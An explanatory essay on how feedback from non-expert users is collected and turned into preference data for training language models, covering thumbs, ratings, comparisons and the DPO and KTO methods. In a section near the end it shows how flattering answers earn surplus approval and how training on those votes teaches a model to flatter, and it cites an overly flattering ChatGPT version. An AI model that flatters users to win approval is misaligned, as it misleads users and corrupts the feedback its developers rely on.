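# How human feedback is elicited from non-expert users, and what that means for the quality of preference data

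## Who are the non-experts, and how does their feedback reach a model?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This training makes it fluent but does not aim to give users the answers they want. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this gap an objective mismatch. Developers narrow it with human feedback, meaning people's judgments of a model's answers. Most of these people are not experts in the task or in machine learning. They press a thumbs-up button in a chat window, choose the better of two answers for pay, or complain in their own words. Elicitation is how a developer gets this feedback. It covers the question, the form of reply allowed, the interface and the timing.

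A shop owner who cannot program might ask a chat assistant for a database query that lists customers with no order in the last 90 days, so that she can send them a discount code. The assistant writes the query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The query matches the customer table with the order table, finds each customer's latest order and keeps those whose latest order is more than 90 days old. It runs without an error and returns a plausible list. But customers who registered and never bought anything have no rows in the order table, so the matching step drops them without warning and the list is too short.

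Database experts make this mistake too. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, found it in Spider, a collection of questions and SQL queries that such experts had prepared. One query should list every singer and how many concerts each has given, but it leaves out singers who have given none.

### Three groups of non-experts

The shop owner is an end user, someone who uses a product for her own purposes and can choose whether to react to an answer. She usually sees a pair of thumb icons under the answer, often with a few preset reasons and a text box that appear after she clicks. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found some such mechanism in 32. An end user knows better than anyone what she wanted, but she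 may be much less sure what she is judging. When the researchers showed a prototype to 13 eBay users, participants disagreed on whether the thumbs referred to the text on the screen or to the whole feature. The forms seldom mention any benefit to her. They typically say that feedback will improve the model, which mainly benefits the company, and some participants doubted that anyone there would read what they wrote.

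Annotators are people whom a developer recruits to judge model answers under written instructions. The most common kind are crowd workers, who are paid to judge answers to other people's requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. A screening test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. It did not select for knowledge of the prompts' topics, and the prompts covered anything from brainstorming to summaries. The contractors had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, which is more support than a general crowd worker can expect, but they could not ask the person who wrote the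 prompt. The researchers told them to infer that person's intent and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and acknowledged that the contractors could misjudge what the user meant. In the shop owner's case, an annotator would see her request and the assistant's query, but not her database or her plan for a discount code.

People who cannot program are a separate group because they cannot read what they have to judge. The group overlaps with the other two, since it includes the shop owner and most crowd workers. Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and no experience with SQL, and showed them a 12-minute video before they began. The students saw a question in English, a tiny database and up to six possible results, but never the SQL queries. They picked the right result or "none of the above". A batch of 30 questions took one to two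 hours and paid 15 dollars, with a bonus of 5 or 10 dollars for close agreement with the researchers' own answers. Some students found the work so boring that they would not want to do it again.

### From one prompt to a trained model

The shop owner's request could end up in a training set. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from OpenAI customers trying earlier versions of the model on a web page, where a recurring notice told them that the company could train on their data. The model writes several answers to each prompt. For the shop owner's request, two of the answers might be query A, which includes customers who have never ordered, and query B, which leaves them out. An annotator reads both and picks one.

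Each comparison is then stored in the preference data as the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, without the annotator's reason or any hesitation. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine answers at a time. They then split each ranking into pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

Next the developers train a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

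$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B, r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the complete query a 2 and the faulty one a 1, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that people will choose the complete query 73% of the time. It would predict 50% if the rewards were equal and about 88% if the difference were 2.

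Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The loss for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. A choice of B also pushes the two rewards in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as hard. A mistaken choice therefore changes the rewards most when the reward model had already ranked the pair correctly.

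The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to both changes no probability. A reward of 2 therefore means only that people tend to prefer the answer to one with a reward of 1, and the answer may still be bad. If both queries had dropped the customers without orders, one of them would still have won the comparison.

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to give higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, so that it doesn't learn to produce odd text that happens to score well. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. One annotator's choice between A and B therefore affects how the model answers prompts that no person has labelled. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning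 from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter route, DPO, which needs no separate reward model because it computes an answer's reward from the language model itself. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before this training, multiplied by a constant. Developers can substitute that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the preference records, without reinforcement learning.

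A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another, so it does not fit this formula directly. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that learn from people, describes two other ways to use feedback. Developers can use a rating directly as a reward, or they can turn feedback into new training examples, for instance by keeping the answers that people approved. Companies do train on thumbs. Frik and colleagues recall that OpenAI named a reward signal based partly on thumbs data as one cause of an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

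### The forms that feedback can take

Wang and colleagues sort feedback into four types. Binary feedback is one of two opposite verdicts, such as like or dislike. Scaled feedback is a position on an ordered scale, such as one to five stars. Natural-language feedback is whatever people say in their own words. A counterfactual example is a text that a person has edited so that the outcome should change, such as a film review changed from favourable to unfavourable.

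The scheme dates from the year before InstructGPT and has no separate category for choosing between two answers. Wang and colleagues classify an experiment with paired summaries as scaled feedback. This is an awkward fit, because someone giving a star rating judges a single answer against their own standard, while someone comparing a pair only has to say which answer is better. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a later survey, treats ranking as a separate format and adds post-editing, in which a person makes small corrections to the model's output.

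Code feedback does not fit neatly into either scheme because it is defined by what people judge rather than by the form of their reply. A thumbs-down on a query, for example, is binary feedback about code. When the reply is corrected code, or an input with its expected output, the closest of the 2021 categories is the counterfactual example. Wang and colleagues use that category for a study in which people proofread the output of a semantic parser, a system that translates questions into formal queries. They also list the study under natural-language feedback, which suggests that they too found the boundary unclear.

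The forms differ in how much trouble they cost and how much they carry. Here is what each would convey if the shop owner had noticed that her list was too short:

| Form | Her reply | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Thumbs-down | Something about the answer, or about the assistant, displeased her. |
| Star rating | Two stars out of five | She is rather dissatisfied, for a reason unknown. |
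| Comparison | The complete query's list over the faulty one's | The complete query did better, though it could still be wrong. |
| Sentence | "Anna registered in spring and she isn't on the list." | One named customer is missing; the cause is left to work out. |
| Corrected example | Three customers, one without orders, and the list she expects, with that customer on it | The faulty query fails this test, whatever the reason for the fault. |

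All five are explicit feedback, which people give in order to judge an answer. Developers can also infer implicit feedback from what users do for other reasons. If the shop owner copies the query and never returns to the conversation, a developer might count that as approval. If she asks the same question again in different words, it looks more like a complaint.

The table makes the generous assumption that she noticed the missing names. The customers on the list she received really have stayed away, and nothing in it shows that others were left out, so she is at least as likely to give it a thumbs-up.

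### Noise, bias, validity and selection effects

Some errors in feedback are random noise and tend to cancel out over many judgments. An annotator who is tired or clicks the wrong button will sometimes favour the faulty query and sometimes the complete one. Zhong and colleagues began with a simple model in which each annotator answers correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random. With two options, half of the random picks are also correct, so 85% of the choices favour the complete query. The reward difference that fits such data is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. Without errors, the fitted difference would grow without limit. Noise shrinks it, but the complete query still gets the higher reward.

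Bias is error in a consistent direction. The complete query needs an extra condition to include customers without orders, which makes it longer and harder to read. If annotators who do not know SQL prefer whichever query looks tidier, and 70 in 100 therefore choose the faulty one, the best-fitting reward difference is about 0.85 in favour of the faulty query. Ten thousand more judgments of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Agreement among annotators does not offer much protection either, because, as *Bridging the Gap* points out, they may all be wrong.

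Validity is the degree to which a recorded answer measures what the developer takes it to measure. It can fail even when nobody makes a mistake in giving feedback. If the shop owner gives a thumbs-up to the short list, she is truthfully reporting her satisfaction, but a developer may wrongly read the click as evidence that the query is correct. Careful annotators can cause a similar problem. "No order in the last 90 days" might or might not cover people who have never ordered, and an annotator who consistently decides that it does not will supply consistent data about a question the owner did not ask. Zhong and colleagues heard from students who had lost time on vague questions like this and could not find out whether the vagueness was real. The interface can also reduce validity if one user clicks the thumb to rate the text and another to rate the whole feature, because both judgments are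 recorded under the same label.

A selection effect arises when the people or occasions that yield feedback differ from those that do not. The shop owner will complain if she looks for Anna and cannot find her. Other owners with the same faulty query will send their discount codes without clicking a rating. Ratings can be very rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a chat tool for software developers, who are more expert than the general public, and found thumbs ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose raw feedback put the share of good answers at 34%, while a corrected estimate put it at 83%. The higher figure depends on the correction being right, but even a roughly similar gap would make the raw percentage useless as a measure of quality.

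Collecting more clicks of the same kind would not close this gap, but some comparisons are still useful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns against comparing its rates with those for ordinary conversations, but treats month-to-month changes within the ratings as informative. This is reasonable as long as the kinds of users who click, and the occasions that prompt them to, stay roughly the same over the period.

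## What does a thumbs-up or thumbs-down tell a model?

Most chat products collect binary feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and users can often skip the form that asks for a reason.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as they worked in May 2023. Clicking either one opened a window with a text box and some checkboxes. Users who asked for a second attempt at an answer could also compare it with the first by marking it as better, worse or the same. They could not change a vote after sending it. By May 2024, OpenAI had replaced the text box with a list of reasons.

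Of 526 ChatGPT users surveyed in 2023, 76% had used the thumbs at some point, 63% had answered the better-or-worse question and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs. Among the 152 people who had written comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common motive. These figures do not measure how common voting is, because the researchers sought out people who gave feedback, partly on forums for AI developers. Someone who has voted may also have rated very few answers. The software developers in *Reading Between the Lines* rated only 0.6% of turns.

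A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can also apply to different amounts of text. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin for sharing chats with researchers, in which users can give a thumb to a single answer or to a whole conversation. A thumbs-down on a conversation with ten answers does not show which one was bad.

### What users think they are rating

Frik and colleagues studied this ambiguity in a project with eBay. Of the 40 products they examined, 8 offered no way to give feedback, including Yelp's and Tripadvisor's AI assistants. The other 32 almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some accepted both kinds on the web but only negative feedback on phones. A developer who pooled those votes would see phone users as less satisfied than web users, even if both groups felt the same.

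The researchers then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to evaluate the feedback tools of 12 products. Each employee rated three of the tools on 11 points, such as how easily users could find the tool and whether its wording was clear. Finally, the 13 eBay users tried the clickable prototype in hour-long video calls. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined that the feature had gone wrong, and thought aloud while showing how they would report the problem.

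All 13 participants noticed the thumbs when they were below the AI's output. They disagreed about what the thumbs covered even when the AI generated a single item, and they disagreed more when a response combined text with recommended listings. Some thought the thumbs rated only the listings, others the listings and the text, and others the whole feature. When the thumbs were on top of a generated image, people were more likely to think they referred to that image, but some didn't see the icons against the picture. The eBay employees expected that giving each part of a response its own thumbs would also confuse people, and would mean more work for anyone who wanted to rate the whole response.

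The shop owner's thumbs-down might therefore mean that the query is wrong, that the explanation is too long, or that she dislikes having an assistant on the page.

Participants mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. They were unsure what a five-star rating covered and found the scale too fine for the question. One said it had "too many shades of gray". A plain text link did not let them vote quickly, and some were unsure how a flag next to the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down. The interviews are good evidence that thumbs are comfortable to use, but they could not show whether thumbs yield better data than stars.

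The thumbs worked less well for reporting serious problems. Participants who imagined an unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily chose them, but some who imagined a harmful answer or a technical fault skipped them and searched the menus for a way to report it, or looked for customer support. Some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. Participants were especially likely to skip the thumbs if they saw them as only a vote and did not expect a form to follow. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option. If users report harmful answers to support and unhelpful ones through the thumbs, a developer who trains only on thumbs data will see too few examples of the failures that matter most.

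### Reasons and text boxes

Most participants liked having preset reasons to choose from, and most thought eight was a reasonable number. Several believed a company would be more likely to act on feedback that combined a preset reason for sorting with a comment for detail.

The labels were harder to get right. Participants took "unsafe" to mean mainly physical danger, but the researchers also meant online threats such as harassment. Those who picked "Stereotyping or bias" also picked "Offensive or inappropriate". Many doubted that they could recognise a legal or privacy violation. Even the eBay employees had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate" in existing products. Most participants were unsure whether they could select several reasons or wrongly assumed that they could not.

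This makes counts of reasons hard to interpret. A user who thinks she may tick only one box will leave out her second complaint, and a product that does not list bias among its reasons will receive few reports of it. Only some of the 32 products listed problems such as harm or bias, and some of those placed them below the first level of choices.

Text boxes can make up for a poor list if people understand what the box is for. When the box was labeled "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)", some participants thought it was only for problems missing from the list. Some also took a small box as a sign that the company wanted a short reply. Votes were also hard to correct, because several products submitted them at the first click and offered no way to withdraw them. When the researchers asked what it would mean if a filled thumb went blank after a second click, some participants said they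 would assume a glitch. Accidental votes can therefore stay in the data permanently, though they only add random noise.

The interviews show that these confusions exist but not how common they are. The 13 participants were all eBay users in the United States, aged 36 to 70, and five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. They reacted to imagined problems in a prototype that the researchers kept adjusting between sessions. eBay funded the project, employed two of the four researchers, supplied all the evaluators and edited the manuscript to remove confidential information, but the two outside researchers planned, ran and analysed the user sessions. Nobody in the study trained a model on the resulting clicks, so how much these misunderstandings harm training can only be inferred.

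### How single verdicts train a model

Reward models and DPO, the direct method from the previous section, learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The shop owner's thumb comes with only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs nothing more than a prompt, an answer and a label that marks the answer as desirable or undesirable. Its full name is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. KTO applies the same idea to answers and minimises this loss:

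$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y')\big]$$

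Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and 𝔼 is the average over D, the set of rated answers. The model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, gives the answer a probability of π_θ(y|x), and a frozen copy from before this training gives it π_ref(y|x). The reward r_θ is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO uses the same reward multiplied by a constant.

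The reference point z₀ is the average reward over answers y′ that the current model would write. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The function σ is again the logistic function, and v is the value of the answer. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off as the reward moves away from the reference point. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and λ_y is whichever weight applies to the answer. The loss includes λ_y only to keep the loss from going below zero.

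Suppose the shop owner's answer is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and training has made each token 10% more likely. The reward is then 100 × ln 1.1, or about 9.5. If z₀ is 4.5, the difference is about 5, and with β at 0.1 the logistic function gives 0.62. With both weights at 1, the loss is 0.38 if she clicked thumbs-up and 0.62 if she clicked thumbs-down. Training lowers the loss by making the answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down.

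The reference point, z₀, is meant to discourage crude changes. If the model drifts in general, z₀ rises too, and an approved answer must gain more than z₀ does to count as an improvement. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log ratios and replacing a negative average with zero. Removing z₀ lowered scores on two reasoning benchmarks by about 4 points each.

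KTO also handles mistaken labels differently from the Bradley–Terry loss. Under Bradley–Terry, a wrong choice pushes hardest when the model had ranked the pair correctly. Under KTO, a click pushes hardest when the reward is near z₀, and the push fades as the reward moves away in either direction. With β at 0.1 and a difference of 50 between the reward and z₀, less than 3% of the maximum push remains. An accidental thumbs-down on an answer that training has strongly favoured therefore changes very little, but unfortunately so does a justified one. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary.

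In the researchers' experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But the labels came from existing preference datasets, not from users clicking thumbs in a product. In most tests, the researchers split each pair and labeled the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive, since a losing answer can still be good.

Two of the KTO paper's tests come closer to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The first used only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, which left KTO with 72% less data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of about 4 points either way, so this is a tie, though a respectable one with so much less data. The second test discarded 90% of the desirable answers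 and gave the rest about 13 times the weight, and KTO still did better than DPO. However, the test discarded answers at random, and real users don't choose at random which answers to leave unrated.

The method is still in use. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same loss to train models that write code, using labels of 1 or 0.

### Pairs made from separate thumbs

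A developer who prefers DPO could try to create preference pairs by matching an approved answer with a rejected one, but two ratings rarely concern the same prompt. The developer might pair the shop owner's thumbs-down on a database query with another user's thumbs-up on a birthday poem. This would record the poem as preferred to the query, even though nobody compared them and the two users may have had quite different standards.

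The mathematics breaks down as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues recall a result from the work on DPO: at the optimum, the reward that DPO computes equals the person's true reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt,

$$r_{\theta^*}(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

where the star on θ marks the ideal trained model, r* is the true reward and Z(x) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x add up to 1. DPO trains on the difference between two rewards. If both answers belong to the same prompt, the last term is the same on both sides and cancels. If they belong to different prompts it remains, and the model may learn about the prompts when it should be learning about the answers. KTO makes no claim that the poem beat the query. It is not entirely free of the problem, because in practice all the answers in a batch share one estimate of z₀, however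 different their prompts are.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) addresses a related problem. If a model writes well and codes badly, its thumbs-up will come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly from coding prompts, so training could confuse topic with quality. The paper weights each thumbs-down by how typical its prompt is of those that received a thumbs-up. A second model estimates the probability of a thumbs-up from the prompt alone, and the weight is that probability divided by the probability of a thumbs-down. If 80% of the ratings on writing prompts are thumbs-up, a rejected piece of writing gets a weight of 4. If only 20% are thumbs-up on coding prompts, a rejected program gets 0.25. This weighting makes the prompts in the two sets more alike, but it cannot recover the opinions of people who never clicked.

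### Who clicks

Users who don't vote can far outnumber those who do. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 8,000 good and 2,000 bad. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good answers and a thumbs-down to 4% of the bad ones, and nobody clicks the wrong button. The developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, so only half the votes are positive even though 80% of the answers were good.

In general, if q is the true share of good answers, a the rate at which users approve good ones and b the rate at which they reject bad ones, the apparent approval A is

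$$A = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

The true odds of a good answer are the apparent odds multiplied by b/a, which is how many times as likely a dissatisfied user is to click as a satisfied one. If the apparent odds are 1 to 1 and b/a is 4, the true odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. But the developer cannot work out b/a from the thumbs alone, because it depends on how many satisfied and dissatisfied users stayed silent. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes that b/a is typically between 1.5 and 6. Under that assumption, an apparent approval of 50% could mean that anywhere from 60% to 86% of answers were good, so statistical corrections need outside information about how users respond.

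If the click rates stay the same and the model improves until 90% of its answers are good, it will receive 90 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and approval will rise from 50% to 69%. Approval moves in the right direction, but its 19-point gain is almost twice the real one.

The skew is also less harmful to training than it looks. KTO does not require the clicks to occur in their true proportions. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the total weight of the desirable answers is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With 80 votes each way, both weights can stay at 1. Every click in the example is still correct, because only good answers get a thumbs-up and only bad ones get a thumbs-down. Serious problems arise when something other than an answer's quality changes the chance of a click.

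### What flattery does to the votes

Flattery could earn more thumbs-ups without improving the answers. Suppose that half of the 10,000 answers open by praising the user's question and the other half go straight to the point. Both halves answer the same kinds of prompts equally well. Praise doubles the share of good answers that users approve, from 1% to 2%, and changes nothing else.

| | Plain answers | Flattering answers |
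|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Good answers | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 40 | 80 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent approval | 50% | 67% |
| True share of good answers | 80% | 80% |

No user in this example made a mistake. Everyone who clicked thumbs-up had received a good answer, and the flattered users were just more likely to say so. Yet a developer who compared the two styles would conclude that flattery raises approval by 17 points.

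A model trained on these votes would learn the same thing. At the start of KTO training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so every reward is zero. If upvotes and downvotes have equal weights, each one then pushes the probability of its answer up or down equally hard. The 40 pushes up and 40 pushes down on plain answers roughly cancel in their effect on style, but the flattering answers get 40 more pushes up than down. Training therefore makes praise more likely without improving quality.

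Giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down equal total weight does not help. With 120 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, the developer could count each thumbs-up as two thirds of a vote. The flattering answers would then have about 53 votes in favour and 40 against, and the plain ones about 27 in favour and 40 against, so training would push the model away from plain answers as well as towards flattering ones. Weighting by prompt does not help either, because both styles of answer were given to the same kinds of prompts. Collecting more votes would only reproduce the flattering answers' surplus of thumbs-up on a larger scale.

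The doubling is an assumption. If praise annoyed enough people into clicking thumbs-down, the model would, by the same arithmetic, learn to stop giving it. There is some evidence, however, that approving clicks favour a pleasant tone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users will give an answer a "Love" reaction, and warns that training on its scores alone would put too much weight on positive tone.

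## Is a rating on a scale better than a choice between two answers?

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer is excellent or barely adequate. Developers who want finer feedback can ask people to rate each answer on a scale, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or to choose the better of two answers.

Developers can train a reward model on ratings by regression. The model predicts each rating, and training reduces the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If the shop owner gives her query a 2 and the model predicts 3.5, the squared error is 2.25. To train on comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula instead.

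### Turning ratings into pairs

A developer who has ratings but needs pairs can subtract one answer's score from the other's. If answer A scored 5 and answer B scored 4, the difference is 1 and A becomes the chosen answer. Scores of 5 and 1 produce the same record, so the size of the difference is lost unless the developer stores it separately.

A difference of zero is a tie, and ties are common. Bansal, Dang and Grover found in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) that people's ratings on a seven-point scale tied for 41% of 500 pairs of answers. Dropping ties would discard two fifths of that data. A developer can also keep a tie by counting it as half a win for each answer, which gives the loss

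$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal, so training pulls them together. That helps if the answers are equally good, but it teaches the model something false if the scale was too coarse to show a difference. How ties are counted also changes evaluation results. A model with 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 65% if each tie counts as half a win and 71% if ties are dropped.

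Pairs converted from ratings may also be worse than pairs that people judged directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rated two answers and then compared them. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on pairs made from ratings performed relatively poorly.

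### People use scales differently

Suppose one rater gives only 4s and 5s, and gives answer A a 4. Another rater gives only scores from 1 to 3, and gives answer B a 3. The raw scores favour A, although A got the first rater's lowest mark and B got the second rater's highest.

The usual correction is to subtract each rater's average from the score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely that rater's scores spread:

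$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

If the first rater gives 4s and 5s equally often, her average is 4.5 and her standard deviation is 0.5, so A's adjusted score is −1. If the second rater gives 1s, 2s and 3s equally often, his average is 2 and his standard deviation is about 0.8, so B's adjusted score is about +1.2, which now puts B well ahead of A.

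The correction assumes that both raters saw answers of roughly equal quality. If the first rater saw only good answers, her 4 may have been accurate, and adjusting it would penalise A unfairly. Random assignment and plenty of ratings per person make this less likely. A developer can arrange both for paid annotators, but a user who rates only one answer gives too little data to estimate the average and spread that the correction needs.

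Raters can use the same scale very differently. In a study of expert aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Scores of 1 or 5 made up 10% of one annotator's ratings and 81% of another's. Annotators agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores.

A comparison avoids much of this problem because a strict rater is equally strict about both answers. Having one person rate both answers and subtracting the scores has the same effect. But people who compare answers differ in how readily they call a tie. In the aesthetic study, some annotators never called one, while one did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group.

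### What a comparison leaves out

A single choice does not show how much better the chosen answer is. Collecting many people's choices on the same pair helps somewhat, since a 95% majority suggests a clearer difference than a 55% majority. But a clear difference may be unimportant. Almost everyone would choose an answer without a typo over the same answer with one, so the Bradley–Terry formula would give the two answers very different rewards.

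A choice also does not show whether either answer is acceptable, which matters when a developer wants to keep only good answers as training examples. A regression model's predictions stay roughly within the original rating scale, so the developer can set a minimum score. Bradley–Terry rewards have no such fixed meaning, and the best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave test answers rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7.

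Some forms let annotators reject both answers. NVIDIA's included the option "Neither response is valid". It had no option for a tie, because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Ties still occurred, because annotators often disagreed about which answer was slightly better, and in 22% of cases their average rating rounded to zero. The researchers excluded those pairs from training, along with another 10% on which annotators disagreed widely.

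Agreement in the remaining data is 0.88, up from 0.49, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of that rise comes from removing disagreements, so the higher figure describes the cleaned dataset, not how reliably people judge answers.

Forcing a choice is riskier when people cannot understand what they are comparing. A shop owner who sees no difference between two SQL queries has to pick one, even though a tie would be more accurate.

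### Evidence from translation

Researchers in machine translation compared the two methods before chat assistants became common. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked university students who knew German and English to judge translations of TED talks. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5. Another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could answer "no preference". Some items appeared twice so the researchers could check whether each student judged them the same way both times.

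| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after adjusting for each student's use of the scale | 0.28 | no such adjustment |
| Students' agreement with their own earlier judgments | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| How easy students found the task (10 = very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Correlation of the reward model's scores with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
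| Translation quality after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The agreement figures again range from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The last row uses BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

Students found comparisons slightly easier than ratings and were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference in consistency was not statistically significant. Agreement between students was nearly the same for both methods until the researchers adjusted the ratings. The reward model nevertheless learned more from ratings, possibly because ratings put all 800 translations on a common scale, while each comparison compared a translation with only one other. The final advantage of ratings was just 0.3 BLEU points, and a test with 800 translations is weak evidence about datasets with tens of thousands of judgments.

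Agreement rose further, to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, when the researchers kept only the students who were most consistent with themselves. A later review, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), uses these figures to argue that ratings are more reliable. That claim is too strong, because the figures come from only the 8 most consistent of 16 raters and the 5 most consistent of 14 comparers, and the researchers used a different cut-off for each group.

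A companion study, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), analysed 148,000 star ratings that real shoppers gave to product titles eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and five stars with the instruction to rate the translation. Half of the titles had an average rating of five stars.

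Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one title for bean seeds one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. The experts also agreed very little with one another, so the task was hard even for them. But shoppers may have been rating something else, such as the photo, the product or the purchase. Participants in the study by Frik and colleagues were similarly unsure what five stars covered.

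The ratings did little or nothing to improve the model. When it learned directly from them, it scored 28.19 BLEU, slightly below its starting point of 28.38 and the same as a model that learned from randomly shuffled ratings. Training only on five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16, so almost all of the gain came from seeing product titles rather than from the stars.

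Feedback from shoppers' searches worked better. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. This raised BLEU only a little further, to 34.52, but the translations contained 68% of the words that shoppers had searched for, instead of 63%.

The eBay result is strong evidence against treating shoppers' star ratings as measures of translation quality, but it doesn't show that comparisons are better, because no shopper compared two translations. A shopper who gives one star out of annoyance with a product might choose between translations just as carelessly.

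### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

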